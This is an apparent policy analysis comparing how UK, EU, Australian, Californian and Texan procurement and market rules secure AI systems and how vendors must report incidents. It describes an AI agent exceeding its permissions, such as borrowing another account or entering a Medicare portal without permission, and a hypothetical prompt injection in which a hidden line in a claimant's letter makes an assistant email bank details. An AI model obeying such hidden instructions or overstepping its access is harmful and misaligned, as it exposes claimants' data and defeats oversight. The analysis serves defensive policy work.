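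Since 2014 the UK has required suppliers bidding for certain public contracts to hold a certificate called Cyber Essentials, or to show they have equivalent controls. The current policy note, the UK government's *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025), binds central government departments, their agencies and associated public bodies, and the National Health Service. Other public bodies can choose to follow it.

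Buyers must ask for proof when, for example, a supplier will handle citizens' home addresses or bank details, or provide a system designed to store government data classified as OFFICIAL, the lowest of three levels. The benefits assistant would meet both conditions. The government also tells buyers not to demand the certificate in every contract, because that would deter small firms with little to protect, such as a sole trader who gives driving lessons to ten people.

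The Cyber Essentials certificate covers five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and security updates. For the basic version, the supplier fills in a questionnaire and an independent certification body reviews the answers, which costs a small firm about £300 to £500 plus tax. This is only somewhat better than self-attestation, because the reviewer doesn't see the supplier's network. Cyber Essentials Plus adds tests of the supplier's systems with widely available attack tools. Suppliers must renew every year, but the government acknowledges that a company that stops installing updates may fall out of compliance much sooner.

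Under the UK government's *PPN 014 (PA 2023)*, suppliers must show their certificate before award, and buyers should verify it as part of due diligence. In exceptional cases a contract can start while a supplier renews an expired certificate, but the supplier must have a valid one by the time it receives any data.

A certificate gives buyers very little information about an AI product. The UK government states that the scheme does not assure specific products or services and is not designed to protect against advanced, targeted attacks. A supplier can also limit the certificate to part of its company, and the certificate doesn't necessarily cover the cloud provider that stores the data. The vendor of the benefits assistant could therefore show a valid certificate for its own office while the assistant runs on another company's servers, so buyers have to check the certificate's scope as well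 as its date.

The UK government tells buyers who need assurance about the product to apply further standards. Its code of practice for the cyber security of AI, the forerunner of the ETSI standard, would be an obvious choice, but neither the Cyber Essentials note nor the government's procurement note on AI contains an instruction to use it. The code is voluntary, so it binds a vendor only if a buyer writes it into the contract.

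The UK government's note on AI, *PPN 017* (2025), is for information and covers central government but not the NHS. It includes three sample questions for bidders. Two are about whether the bidder used AI to write its bid, and the third is about whether the product or service includes AI. None is about security, and buyers should not score the answers. A buyer can write and score its own questions if the tender documents explain how. A British welfare agency could therefore ask every bidder for results from adaptive attack tests, though the note does not suggest this. It does suggest controls to stop suppliers training AI on confidential government information, such as tender documents or video meeting transcripts.

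According to the Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance*, central departments and their associated bodies also have to follow a digital playbook, which includes guidance on AI, on a "comply or explain" basis. This is weaker than a rule because a buyer can depart from the playbook, but it has to give a reason.

Under the UK government's *PPN 025* (2026) and its accompanying *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026), central government buyers should identify AI purchases worth £5 million or more in three categories: hardware, AI in critical national infrastructure, and AI that handles sensitive or personal information. They should consult the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) about these purchases before deciding how to buy. The £5 million includes estimated usage charges over the life of the contract, so an assistant with a low starting price could still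 qualify. The guidance lists no controls. It mainly addresses whether the UK could still get the technology in a crisis, rather than whether instructions in a stranger's letter could make an assistant leak a file.

The security evidence required for the same assistant also depends on how the vendor sells it. Suppliers on G-Cloud, the government's catalogue of cloud services, don't need Cyber Essentials to be listed. They must comply with a separate set of cloud security principles, and each buyer is supposed to check that the risks are acceptable before awarding a contract. The Crown Commercial Service's *Required compliance, accreditations and insurance*, a draft list of conditions for a planned marketplace, would require every supplier to hold Cyber Essentials Plus, a stricter certificate.

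### The European Union's rules for products

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Annex III lists evaluating whether people qualify for public benefits as a high-risk use, so the assistant would probably be high-risk if caseworkers used it to assess claims. The vendor might argue that the assistant isn't high-risk because it only does preparatory work, such as summarising files. The vendor would then have to document this argument before selling the assistant, and national authorities could ask to see the documentation.

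The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, vendors must also take measures against poisoned training data, tampered model components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The requirement very likely covers prompt injection, although the term does not appear in the article, because an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter is an outsider's attempt to alter the system's outputs.

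That makes Article 15 more specific about attacks on AI than anything in GSA's March draft, but it is much less specific about how good the defences must be. The law requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and leaves measuring accuracy and robustness to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. A vendor whose assistant obeys 2 hostile letters in 300 cannot tell from the law whether that is good enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to connect their legal terms with machine learning research.

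An outsider will not necessarily check the vendor's compliance, either. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, some biometric systems need an assessment by a "notified body", an outside firm that a national authority has approved. For the other categories in Annex III, including benefits, the vendor examines its own quality system and technical documents. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these categories, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. The Pentagon's experience with CMMC suggests that having enough notified bodies could be the harder condition to meet.

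#### When the rules start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

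Systems already on the market by the relevant date get a further reprieve until the vendor significantly changes the design. Later copies of the same design also qualify, because the rule looks at when the vendor sold the first unit of that type and model. The reprieve has no fixed end date for systems sold to private customers, but it ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

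So if the vendor launches its assistant in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design to a Spanish welfare agency for 32 months after the rules start without meeting Article 15. Few AI products go that long without a significant change, but the grace period gives vendors a reason to describe their changes as minor. An agency that signs a contract before 2030 should require compliance from the first day instead of waiting for the law.

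#### The Cyber Resilience Act

A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, covers software and connected devices in general. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, ship them with secure default settings, keep a list of software components, and fix flaws for a support period of normally at least five years. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but some of the more sensitive kinds need an outside assessor.

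The European Union treats a high-risk AI system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, so that vendors don't have to prove the same thing twice. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the 2026 amendments copied it into the AI Act. It applies only to the extent that the vendor's declaration of conformity, a signed statement that the product meets EU law, covers Article 15's requirements. A buyer should read the declaration and check that the supporting risk assessment covers hidden instructions and poisoned data as well as ordinary software bugs.

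The shortcut may not apply to the benefits assistant. The Cyber Resilience Act covers cloud processing that a product needs to function, but generally not standalone web services. If caseworkers use the assistant only through a browser, its vendor may have to show compliance with Article 15 directly.

### The EU's contract template

Public buyers in the EU can also use the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). According to the Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, the first version came out in September 2023, and the update comes with a commentary and a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk. The clauses are optional, and the Commission describes them as a working document that does not reflect its official position. A buyer could make them binding today, a year before the law applies, by putting them in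 a contract.

Some of the terms would help the benefits agency a good deal. The vendor must test the system before delivery against measures and thresholds set in advance. If the buyer asks, the vendor must run the tests in the buyer's environment, with the same permissions and email restrictions. The vendor must also keep the system's logs for the whole contract and hand them over at the end. Real-time access to the logs is optional, but an agency with its own security staff should take it.

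The security clause is much thinner. It calls for an appropriate level of cybersecurity and leaves the measures to an annex. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, points out that this annex is almost blank and calls the clause "an empty shell". Buyers with the skill to write the annex well would hardly need the template, and Sanchez-Graells expects most buyers to fill it with whatever standard is available or whatever the vendor suggests.

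This criticism is right about the text, but buyers can now fill a blank annex more easily by citing ETSI's AI security standard, which was unfinished when Sanchez-Graells was writing. The objection that standards bodies do not reliably aim for a high level of protection still applies, and ETSI's vaguer provisions give it some support.

The template also requires the vendor to reduce risks until what remains is acceptable, but it lets the vendor judge what is acceptable. For an assistant that reads medical records, the agency should change this term so that the agency makes that judgment instead of the "Supplier".

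### How a market law differs from a purchase condition

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act bind companies that sell in the EU even if they never bid for a public contract. For example, a firm that sells high-risk AI only to private employers must meet the AI Act's Article 15. Cyber Essentials and GSA's clause apply only to companies that want government business and some of their suppliers.

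The difference matters most for the company that trained the model. In the US, many vendors complained that GSA wanted promises only their model developer could keep, even though the developer had signed nothing. The European Union can put duties on the developer directly. Under the 2026 amendments, when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Companies that supply models or components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing on the information and access they will provide. If many developers rule out high-risk conversion, a vendor of benefits software will have fewer models to choose from, but it will know before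 it starts building whether the developer has to help it.

Enforcement also differs. An agency enforces its own contract, but it may be reluctant to switch off an assistant it relies on every day over a missing control. A market regulator doesn't depend on the assistant to process claims, but it has thousands of products to watch and may never examine the one that the agency's staff use constantly.

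Contracts can keep up with new attacks better than laws can. An agency can add a test for a new attack to its next solicitation within weeks. The EU took until 2024 to pass the AI Act and then delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months. A law for the whole market also has to be general, because legislators cannot know that a particular assistant reads letters from strangers and can send email.

For ordinary purchases, the law and the contract complement each other reasonably well. The Cyber Resilience Act requires EU governments to ensure that buyers take its security requirements into account, and lets them add stricter conditions for particular purposes if necessary and proportionate. The law can then cover secure defaults and protection from known flaws, which every customer needs, while the contract covers permissions and approved addresses. Defence ministries have to rely more on their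 contracts, because the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Australia

Australia examines the system more closely than the UK does. Its Protective Security Policy Framework binds most federal agencies, which choose their controls from the Australian Signals Directorate's Information Security Manual. The manual calls for an assessor from the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) to assess cloud providers and their services at least every 24 months.

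An IRAP assessor reports which controls are in place and how well they work, but doesn't pass or fail the service. An agency official reads the report and decides whether to authorise the system. This process is similar to FedRAMP's and has the same weakness for AI. Its advantage over a certificate is that the agency sees the gaps and can judge whether they matter for its own use.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees the government's technology buying, publishes AI procurement guidance and optional model clauses. The clauses cover both AI systems that an agency buys and AI that a seller uses while providing some other service. They would therefore apply to a consultancy that uses its own chatbot in its work for an agency, a case that GSA's clause generally leaves out.

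Australia can also bind all its agencies quickly. In February 2025 the Department of Home Affairs issued a mandatory direction under the framework telling agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The direction excludes a particular supplier, so it does not improve the security of the AI products that agencies still use.

### California and Texas

California has focused on disclosure. Under its 2024 purchasing rules, bidders must tell the state in writing if they will deliver generative AI or use it for work that materially affects a state system, the state's risk or the performance of the contract. They describe the AI on a standard form. The state can then add special AI terms to the contract or reject a bid it considers too risky, and it can disqualify bidders that fail to disclose.

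California's disclosure requirement is stronger than the UK's unscored question because the vendor's answer has consequences. It is also better timed than the disclosure in GSA's March draft because it comes before award. But the form mostly records what the vendor chooses to write, and the state has to decide case by case what level of security is acceptable. California therefore requires disclosure but has only part of a minimum security baseline.

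California also passed a market law, SB 53, in 2025. It required the largest AI developers to publish, among other things, how they protect the weights of unreleased models against theft. The law applied whether or not a developer sold anything to the state.

Texas has taken nearly the opposite approach to California's purchasing rules. Since 2022, its agencies have been allowed to buy only cloud services certified under TX-RAMP, the state's version of FedRAMP. The requirements are stricter for services that handle confidential data, and the state's Department of Information Resources reviews the vendor's evidence. The programme sets a real minimum, but it was designed for cloud services in general. A cloud-hosted AI benefits assistant would need certification but would not have to show that it can withstand instructions hidden in its input.

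### Selling to all of them

| Text | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | Who checks security |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Cyber Essentials note | Yes, for certain contracts | Suppliers to central government and the NHS | A certification body reviews a questionnaire; Plus adds technical tests |
| UK note on AI in procurement | No | Central government buyers | Nobody, unless the buyer adds its own questions |
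| EU AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 for Annex III uses | Vendors of high-risk AI in the EU | The vendor, except for some biometric systems and regulated products |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mostly from December 2027 | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Usually the manufacturer; an outside assessor for some products |
| EU model clauses | Only if the buyer adopts them | Vendors whose contracts contain them | The vendor, with documents and tests for the buyer |
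| Australian security framework and manual | Yes, for most federal agencies | Systems that hold government data | An IRAP assessor reports and the agency decides |
| Australian model AI clauses | Only if the buyer adopts them | Vendors whose contracts contain them | The buyer |
| California's AI disclosure rules | Yes | Bidders for state contracts that involve generative AI | The state reviews the vendor's form |
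| TX-RAMP | Yes | Cloud services sold to Texas agencies | The state reviews the vendor's evidence |

A vendor that sells the assistant to all these governments must repeatedly prove some of the same basic things. All of the cloud and company checks cover, in some form, who has administrator access and how quickly the vendor installs security updates. Over six years, the vendor would need six Cyber Essentials certificates and three IRAP assessments, on top of whatever FedRAMP requires. It would also explain three times which AI it uses: on California's form, in answer to the UK's sample question, and in its notice to GSA.

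Yet none of the binding texts in the table clearly requires the vendor to show an outsider, before the contract is awarded, how the assistant handles a hostile letter. Article 15 comes closest, but under it the vendor assesses itself. A company could therefore spend a great deal on compliance in five jurisdictions and still have only its own staff test its most serious weakness.

Governments have started to accept each other's evidence in a few cases. Texas accepts a FedRAMP authorization in place of its own review, although FedRAMP does not accept Texas's review in return. UK buyers must by law accept equivalents to Cyber Essentials, but the UK government warns that ISO 27001, a widely used international security standard, is not enough alone. A company can leave some of the five Cyber Essentials controls out of the scope of its ISO certificate, and an ISO assessor is unlikely to test them.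 An accepted equivalent should normally be verified by a competent independent party, and this is compulsory for equivalents to Cyber Essentials Plus.

The ISO example shows why mutual recognition has to start with the scope and method of an assessment, not the name on the certificate. To accept a FedRAMP assessment of the assistant, for example, Australian officials would need to know that the assessor had examined the same version of the product with the same tools switched on. They would need a table matching the American controls to the Australian ones, so that the vendor had to supply evidence only for the gaps. They would also need the full report and a promise that American officials would tell them if the authorization was suspended.

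Self-assessment makes it much harder for governments to recognise each other's checks. If a Spanish agency's only evidence is the vendor's own declaration under the AI Act, a British agency that recognises that evidence is accepting a foreign self-attestation. The UK could reasonably refuse, and the vendor would have to pay for an outside assessment anyway. Governments that want to spare their vendors duplicate checks abroad therefore have a reason to require a good independent check at home, at least for systems that handle sensitive data.

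Some matters will always need local assessment. An Australian assessor cannot determine whether another country's courts could order the vendor to hand over British case files, and no foreign laboratory can test the permissions on a Texas agency's file system. But resistance to hidden instructions depends largely on the model and the software around it, which are often the same everywhere. If governments agreed on a common test, one competent laboratory could run it on each new version for all of them, and each agency would only have to test its own settings.

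## What must vendors report after a security incident?

An attacker may still compromise an assistant that passed every test before the benefits agency awarded the contract. The vendor or one of its suppliers will often see the first signs because they run the servers. The agency can't switch off the assistant's email or warn claimants until it knows about the incident.

### The parts of a reporting duty

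A reporting duty has seven parts: the event that triggers it, the deadline, the recipient, the contents, the updates, the evidence the vendor must keep, and the rules on sharing the report. GSA's March 2026 draft of its AI clause is a convenient example because it covers most of these parts in half a page, though it never took effect.

GSA set a deadline of 72 hours from discovery for vendors to report any "confirmed or suspected incident". Counting from discovery is fair, since nobody can report an attack they haven't noticed, but it gives more time to a vendor that seldom reads its logs. Including suspected incidents helps a little because a vendor could not wait for proof before reporting, although it could still argue about when a vague worry became a suspicion.

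The "Contractor or Service Provider" had to send the report to CISA, through an online form, and to the contracting officer and any other contacts the government had named. If a small firm sold an assistant that ran on a large developer's model, each company could assume that the other had filed. A contract should require one named company to file and let the others file as well.

The draft listed five things to include, as far as the vendor knew them at the time: the nature and scope of the incident, the data affected, the steps already taken, a timeline for full resolution, and measures to prevent a recurrence. That would be enough for a conventional incident such as a stolen laptop, but for an AI assistant, the agency's staff also need the model version, the text that caused the behaviour and the tools that were switched on to reproduce the attack.

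Vendors then had to send daily updates until the incident was resolved. That point is clear for a stolen password but less clear for prompt injection, because a vendor that blocks one attack cannot promise that the next one will fail. The contract could define "resolved" as the point when the vendor has blocked the attack and identified everyone whose data it exposed.

The vendor had to keep logs, forensic images (exact copies of affected disks) and other evidence for at least 90 days from the incident. If an intruder copied case files on 1 March and the vendor didn't notice until 20 May, it could delete the evidence ten days later. Under the Pentagon's equivalent clause, the 90 days run from the report, which avoids this problem.

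The draft requires vendors to delete government data when a contract ends. This could also destroy evidence, because the letter that carried the attack is government data. The government could override the rule in writing, so an agency that ends a contract because of a breach should first order the vendor in writing to keep the evidence.

GSA wrote little about whether the government could pass on what vendors reported. The draft barred the government from disclosing a vendor's confidential information unless the law required it. But its definition of "Government" was broad enough that one agency could probably warn another. It would have been harder to warn a private hospital that used the same model.

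### What the October clause requires

According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), GSA narrowed the trigger in June to incidents that affect the handling of government data, but kept the 72-hour clock and the daily updates. Letson and colleagues explain that the prime contractor would also have had a separate duty to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours if it knew that any company in its supply chain was not following the clause.

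The version in force since 19 October limits this second duty to "material" violations, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It also keeps the seven-day notice requirement that Will quotes for changes that weaken safeguards.

Neither notice can replace an incident report. A vendor that moves case files to an unapproved server violates the clause even if nobody attacks the server. But an attack may also succeed against a vendor that has kept every promise in its contract, leaving no violation to report. The seven-day notice covers changes to the service, such as an update that loosens a filter, but an attack can succeed without any such change.

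The word "material" also leaves the first judgment to the vendor. If a subcontractor's engineer opened one claimant's file without a good reason, the vendor might call that immaterial and the claimant might disagree. An agency should check that the contract it signs requires an incident report and the preservation of evidence as well as the two notices, and add whatever is missing.

### Other reporting clocks

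Vendors on an authorized federal cloud already have a much shorter deadline, because FedRAMP requires cloud providers to report suspected and confirmed incidents within one hour of identifying them. Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* described the deadlines in the March draft as ranging from one to 72 hours. The one-hour figure probably refers to FedRAMP's deadline, because the draft gave FedRAMP's procedures priority wherever they conflicted with the contract.

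The Pentagon's contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 requires contractors whose systems hold sensitive defence information to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. In July, the Pentagon suspended the next phase of CMMC, its cybersecurity certification programme, but still required compliance with the clause (Department of War, 2026). Subcontractors report directly to the Pentagon and give the prime contractor the report's reference number, so a slow prime contractor cannot delay the report.

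Two wider federal rules are pending. One covers "controlled unclassified information", a category that would probably include claimants' medical details. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*, reported in October that contractors would have 72 hours to report a breach, up from eight in the January 2025 proposal. The other rule, which the government proposed in October 2023 and has not finalised, covers cyber incidents at technology contractors generally. It would require them to report to CISA within eight hours, provide updates every 72 hours, and preserve relevant data for at least a year.

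In 2022, Congress passed a separate law for critical infrastructure, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. It gives covered companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The duties depend on CISA's final rule, which was due in October 2025. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover companies that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government, so it could apply to the benefits vendor even though a benefits assistant is not critical infrastructure in the usual sense.

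The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act started on 11 September 2026, more than a year before its main security requirements take effect. Manufacturers must report severe incidents and any flaw in their product that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later. They must also tell affected users. The law may not cover a vendor whose AI assistant runs only in a browser.

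The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems and will, in practice, take effect when the other high-risk rules do. Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Under a voluntary code of practice, that means within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

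New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 cover companies that develop frontier models (the most powerful AI models), whether or not the companies sell to government.

| Duty | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Material violation of the clause | 72 hours | Contracting officer | In force where a contract contains it |
| GSA clause | Change that weakens safeguards or makes outputs worse | 7 days | The government | The same |
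| DFARS 252.204-7012 | Cyber incident affecting sensitive defence information or the systems that hold it | 72 hours from discovery | The Pentagon | In force |
| FedRAMP | Suspected or confirmed incident in an authorized service | 1 hour from identification | Agency customers, CISA and FedRAMP | In force |
| Federal rule on controlled unclassified information | Breach of that information | 72 hours | The government | Near completion in October |
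| Federal rule on cyber incidents | Possible security incident at a technology contractor | 8 hours from discovery | CISA | Proposed |
| Critical-infrastructure law | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 after a payment | CISA | Depends on CISA's final rule |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours, then 72, then a final report | National response team and the EU's cyber agency | Since September 2026 |
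| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market regulator | From December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a highly capable general-purpose model | Without undue delay | AI Office | In force |
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | In force |
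| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident at a large developer of frontier models | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |

A vendor subject to several of these duties could meet the shortest deadline for all of them, but the reports also go to different recipients. If the model's developer reports to California or to the AI Office, the benefits agency may not be told. An agency that wants to be notified of incidents usually has to require it in its contract.

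### Which events count as an incident?

The March draft took its definition of an incident from FISMA, the federal law on information security. It covers events that, "without lawful authority", actually or imminently endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

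Congress wrote this with ordinary computer systems in mind. The table applies it and GSA's two later triggers to five events that could happen to an AI system.

| Event | March draft (FISMA definition) | June draft (handling of government data) | October notice (material violation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the model's weights | Yes, though the developer has signed nothing | Only if the theft also affects government data | Only if somebody broke a term of the clause |
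| A hidden instruction makes the assistant leak files | Yes | Yes | Only if somebody broke a term of the clause |
| The developer finds poisoned training data before it does harm | Probably, if the model is already in service | Probably not | Probably not |
| An agent exceeds its permissions with no attacker involved | Yes, if it breaks a written policy | Yes, if it opens government data | Possibly |
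| Researchers find a flaw in a model that many agencies use | No, until somebody is about to exploit it | No | No |

The FISMA definition of an incident covers the theft of model weights, because weights are information and stealing them breaches their confidentiality. Read just as literally, it also covers a virus on a computer in the vendor's payroll office. GSA's June wording excluded such cases, but it also excluded most thefts of weights. The agency should want those thefts reported, since a stolen copy helps attackers prepare.

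Some laws aimed at AI developers have weak reporting requirements. California's SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California under that provision. The EU's code of practice is stronger, giving developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

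A prompt injection that leaks files is clearly reportable. The case is harder when the assistant obeys a hidden instruction but the mail server blocks the resulting email. No data has leaked, but the model failed and only the last control worked. The FISMA definition probably covers this because the data was in imminent danger. But requiring a report within 72 hours and daily updates for every blocked email would give the agency too much paperwork. A monthly list of blocked attempts would be enough, with an immediate report when the same trick appears in several letters.

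The phrase "without lawful authority" makes it harder to tell whether vendors must report poisoned data, because an attacker may have put the misleading text on their own website, which is usually legal, and waited for the developer to collect it. Timing matters too. There is little to report if the developer removes the text before training, but if it discovers the poisoning after agencies have started to use the model, the agencies need to know even if nobody has triggered the bad behaviour, since only they know which decisions relied on the model.

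When an agent exceeds its permissions by itself, whether the event counts as an incident depends mostly on the second half of the definition, which covers policy violations. An assistant that borrows another account to open a file has violated a security policy, provided the agency has one that applies to software as well as staff. If an assistant stays within permissions that somebody set too wide, for instance by reading 400 files to answer a question about one, there may be no violation. The agency can easily fix this by writing an acceptable use policy for the agent, which would make such behaviour reportable under the existing definition.

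A flaw differs from the other four events because it has not yet caused an incident. Suppose researchers find a phrase that makes a popular model ignore its instructions, and forty agencies use the model. The incident definition does not cover the flaw, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires a report only once somebody is exploiting it. Each agency would discover the flaw only after the model wrote a bad letter. ETSI's provision on threats that a developer cannot resolve would cover much of this gap if the contract included it.

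### A malicious letter, hour by hour

Suppose the benefits agency buys its assistant from a prime contractor, a small firm that uses another company's model. The contract copies the March draft's reporting terms. Somebody has set the assistant's permissions too broadly, and the list of approved email addresses includes one for a charity that has closed. An attacker has bought the charity's old web domain and now receives its email.

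| Hour | What happens | The reporting clock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday, 10:00) | A caseworker opens a claim. The assistant follows a hidden line in the claimant's letter and drafts an email containing ten people's bank details. The caseworker approves it by mistake. | Not running, because nobody has noticed |
| 26 (Tuesday, noon) | The model developer's automated monitoring finds the same hidden line in requests from several customers. | Running for the developer only if it has agreed to one |
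| 50 (Wednesday, noon) | The developer confirms that the trick works and emails the prime contractor's account manager. | The same |
| 74 (Thursday, noon) | The account manager returns from leave and forwards the email to the security team. | The contractor's 72 hours start, by its own count |
| 146 (Sunday, noon) | The contractor files CISA's form and emails the contracting officer. | The contractor meets its deadline |
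| 167 (Monday, 09:00) | The contracting officer reads the email and calls the agency's security team. | The agency's own clock is about to start |

The contractor has met its deadline, even though the agency's security team hears about the theft only an hour short of a week after it happened. If a strict contracting officer argued that the contractor discovered the incident on Wednesday, when the email reached its account manager, the deadline would have been only a day earlier. Federal agencies themselves must report an incident to CISA within an hour of their security team identifying it.

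Reporting first stalls at the developer, which has no contract with the agency. Its standard terms may promise the prime contractor only reasonable notice, and the prime contractor may lack the leverage to demand more, as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned. GSA's June draft could have made this problem worse, because it required logs that did not record the data itself. The developer might know that eleven customers received the hidden line, but not whose bank details left the system.

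Notice can also be delayed if it goes to the wrong person. Developers tend to have a sales contact at each customer, and contracting officers are experts in contracts who may not check email on a Sunday. The March draft required vendors to notify other government contacts only if the government had supplied their details, so an agency that never gave its vendor a phone number for security incidents is partly responsible for the delay.

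If each company in a chain may take 72 hours to report after hearing from the one before, a chain of three can take nine days, not counting weekends. A contract can prevent this by starting the clock when any company in the chain discovers the incident. The prime contractor would then have a strong reason to demand quick notice from its suppliers. The Pentagon's rule requires subcontractors to report to it directly, which works even if the prime contractor fails to act.

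An agency may also learn of an incident before the vendor does, for example when a claimant phones to say that money is missing. The March draft required vendors to provide a channel through which the government could report "operational concerns" without classifying them as incidents. An agency should use such a channel within an hour of learning of the problem, because the developer can block the hidden line for every other customer.

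If the developer had phoned the agency's security desk at noon on Tuesday, the agency could have warned the ten claimants and their banks six days sooner, though it could not have recovered the bank details. It could also have searched its other letters for the same line before the assistant read them.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody who knew, including OpenAI, told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

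The delay was between 63 days (June 30 to September 1) and 121 days (June 1 to September 30). A 72-hour deadline would have passed long before then if it ran from the breach. Most deadlines run from discovery, though, so whether OpenAI would have missed such a deadline depends on when its staff found out what the agent had done. Under the March draft's rule on evidence, a vendor could have deleted its logs 90 days after the breach, quite possibly before the government knew to ask for them.

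No procurement contract appears to have covered the breach. The agent entered the portal as an intruder would, and nothing suggests that OpenAI supplied the portal or worked on it. Even if OpenAI had been selling a chatbot to another Australian agency, the reporting clause in that contract would typically have covered only the chatbot and that agency's data.

Australia's general data breach law would not have filled the gap either. It requires notification from the organisation that holds the personal information. Here that was presumably the government, which could not report a breach it did not know about. SB 53 applies to OpenAI as a Californian developer of frontier models, but a breach with minor effects probably does not meet its definition of a critical safety incident.

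A government could require every AI vendor, as a condition of any sale, to report promptly when one of the vendor's AI systems enters a government system without permission, even if the contract does not cover that AI system. This would add almost no burden for honest vendors, and most large AI companies want some government business. But the requirement would not bind developers that sell nothing to the government or criminals running downloaded models. For those cases, a legislature has to impose the duty on developers directly and define the trigger by what the system did, because a threshold of death or injury would miss most break-ins.

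### Proposals for reporting incidents and flaws

*Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (OECD, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, of which only seven are mandatory. That ratio seems about right for a contract, because a vendor can answer seven questions on the first day, while a form with 29 compulsory fields would arrive late or full of guesses. *AI Incidents* (2025), written by Dixon and Frase for CSET, proposes a common set of components for mandatory reports, including the type of incident, the severity of the harm and technical data about the system.

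Common fields are useful mainly because they make reports easier to compare. If forty agencies each receive a free-text letter about "anomalous model behaviour", nobody will notice that all forty describe the same hidden line of text. A clerk with a spreadsheet could spot the pattern if each report gave the model version and the kind of attack.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) dealt with flaws that outsiders find. It proposed a standard flaw report, disclosure programmes at AI companies with legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, and a coordination centre to pass each report to everyone it concerns. The centre would help most when several agencies use the same model. A researcher who finds a phrase that defeats one company's model can usually work out how to tell that company, but doesn't know which agencies use the model or whether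 the same phrase defeats other models.

CISA already receives incident reports. If it also received agencies' AI bills of materials through procurement, it could match a new flaw to the agencies affected and warn them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a related centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing information about AI security threats. A central list of every agency's AI components would be a valuable target for spies, so CISA would have to protect it at least as well as the agencies protect their files.

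In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and considered, among other questions, whether to collect near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. Collecting them seems well worthwhile for AI assistants, because containment controls should turn most attacks into near misses. An agency that receives reports only of successful thefts can't learn from the many attempts that its mail server blocked.

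A contract could also add a separate reporting trigger for agents that break their limits unprompted, using the "control incident" from NIST, NSA and CISA's 2026 practices. The parties would then not have to argue about whether software can act "without lawful authority".

### Confidential or public reports

Public reports would help those without a contract with the vendor. Claimants could watch their bank accounts, other governments could check their own assistants, and future buyers could see which vendors had incidents and how they handled them. Publication would also make it harder for an agency to hide an incident that embarrasses it as much as the vendor.

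However, a detailed public report can teach other criminals the attack. The risk lasts longer with AI than with most software. A vendor can often repair an ordinary flaw and publish the details afterwards, but a trick that defeats one model may work on others, and a patch may block only one wording of it. Confidentiality also encourages companies to report more, and sooner. In the best-known example, US pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before sharing the lessons.

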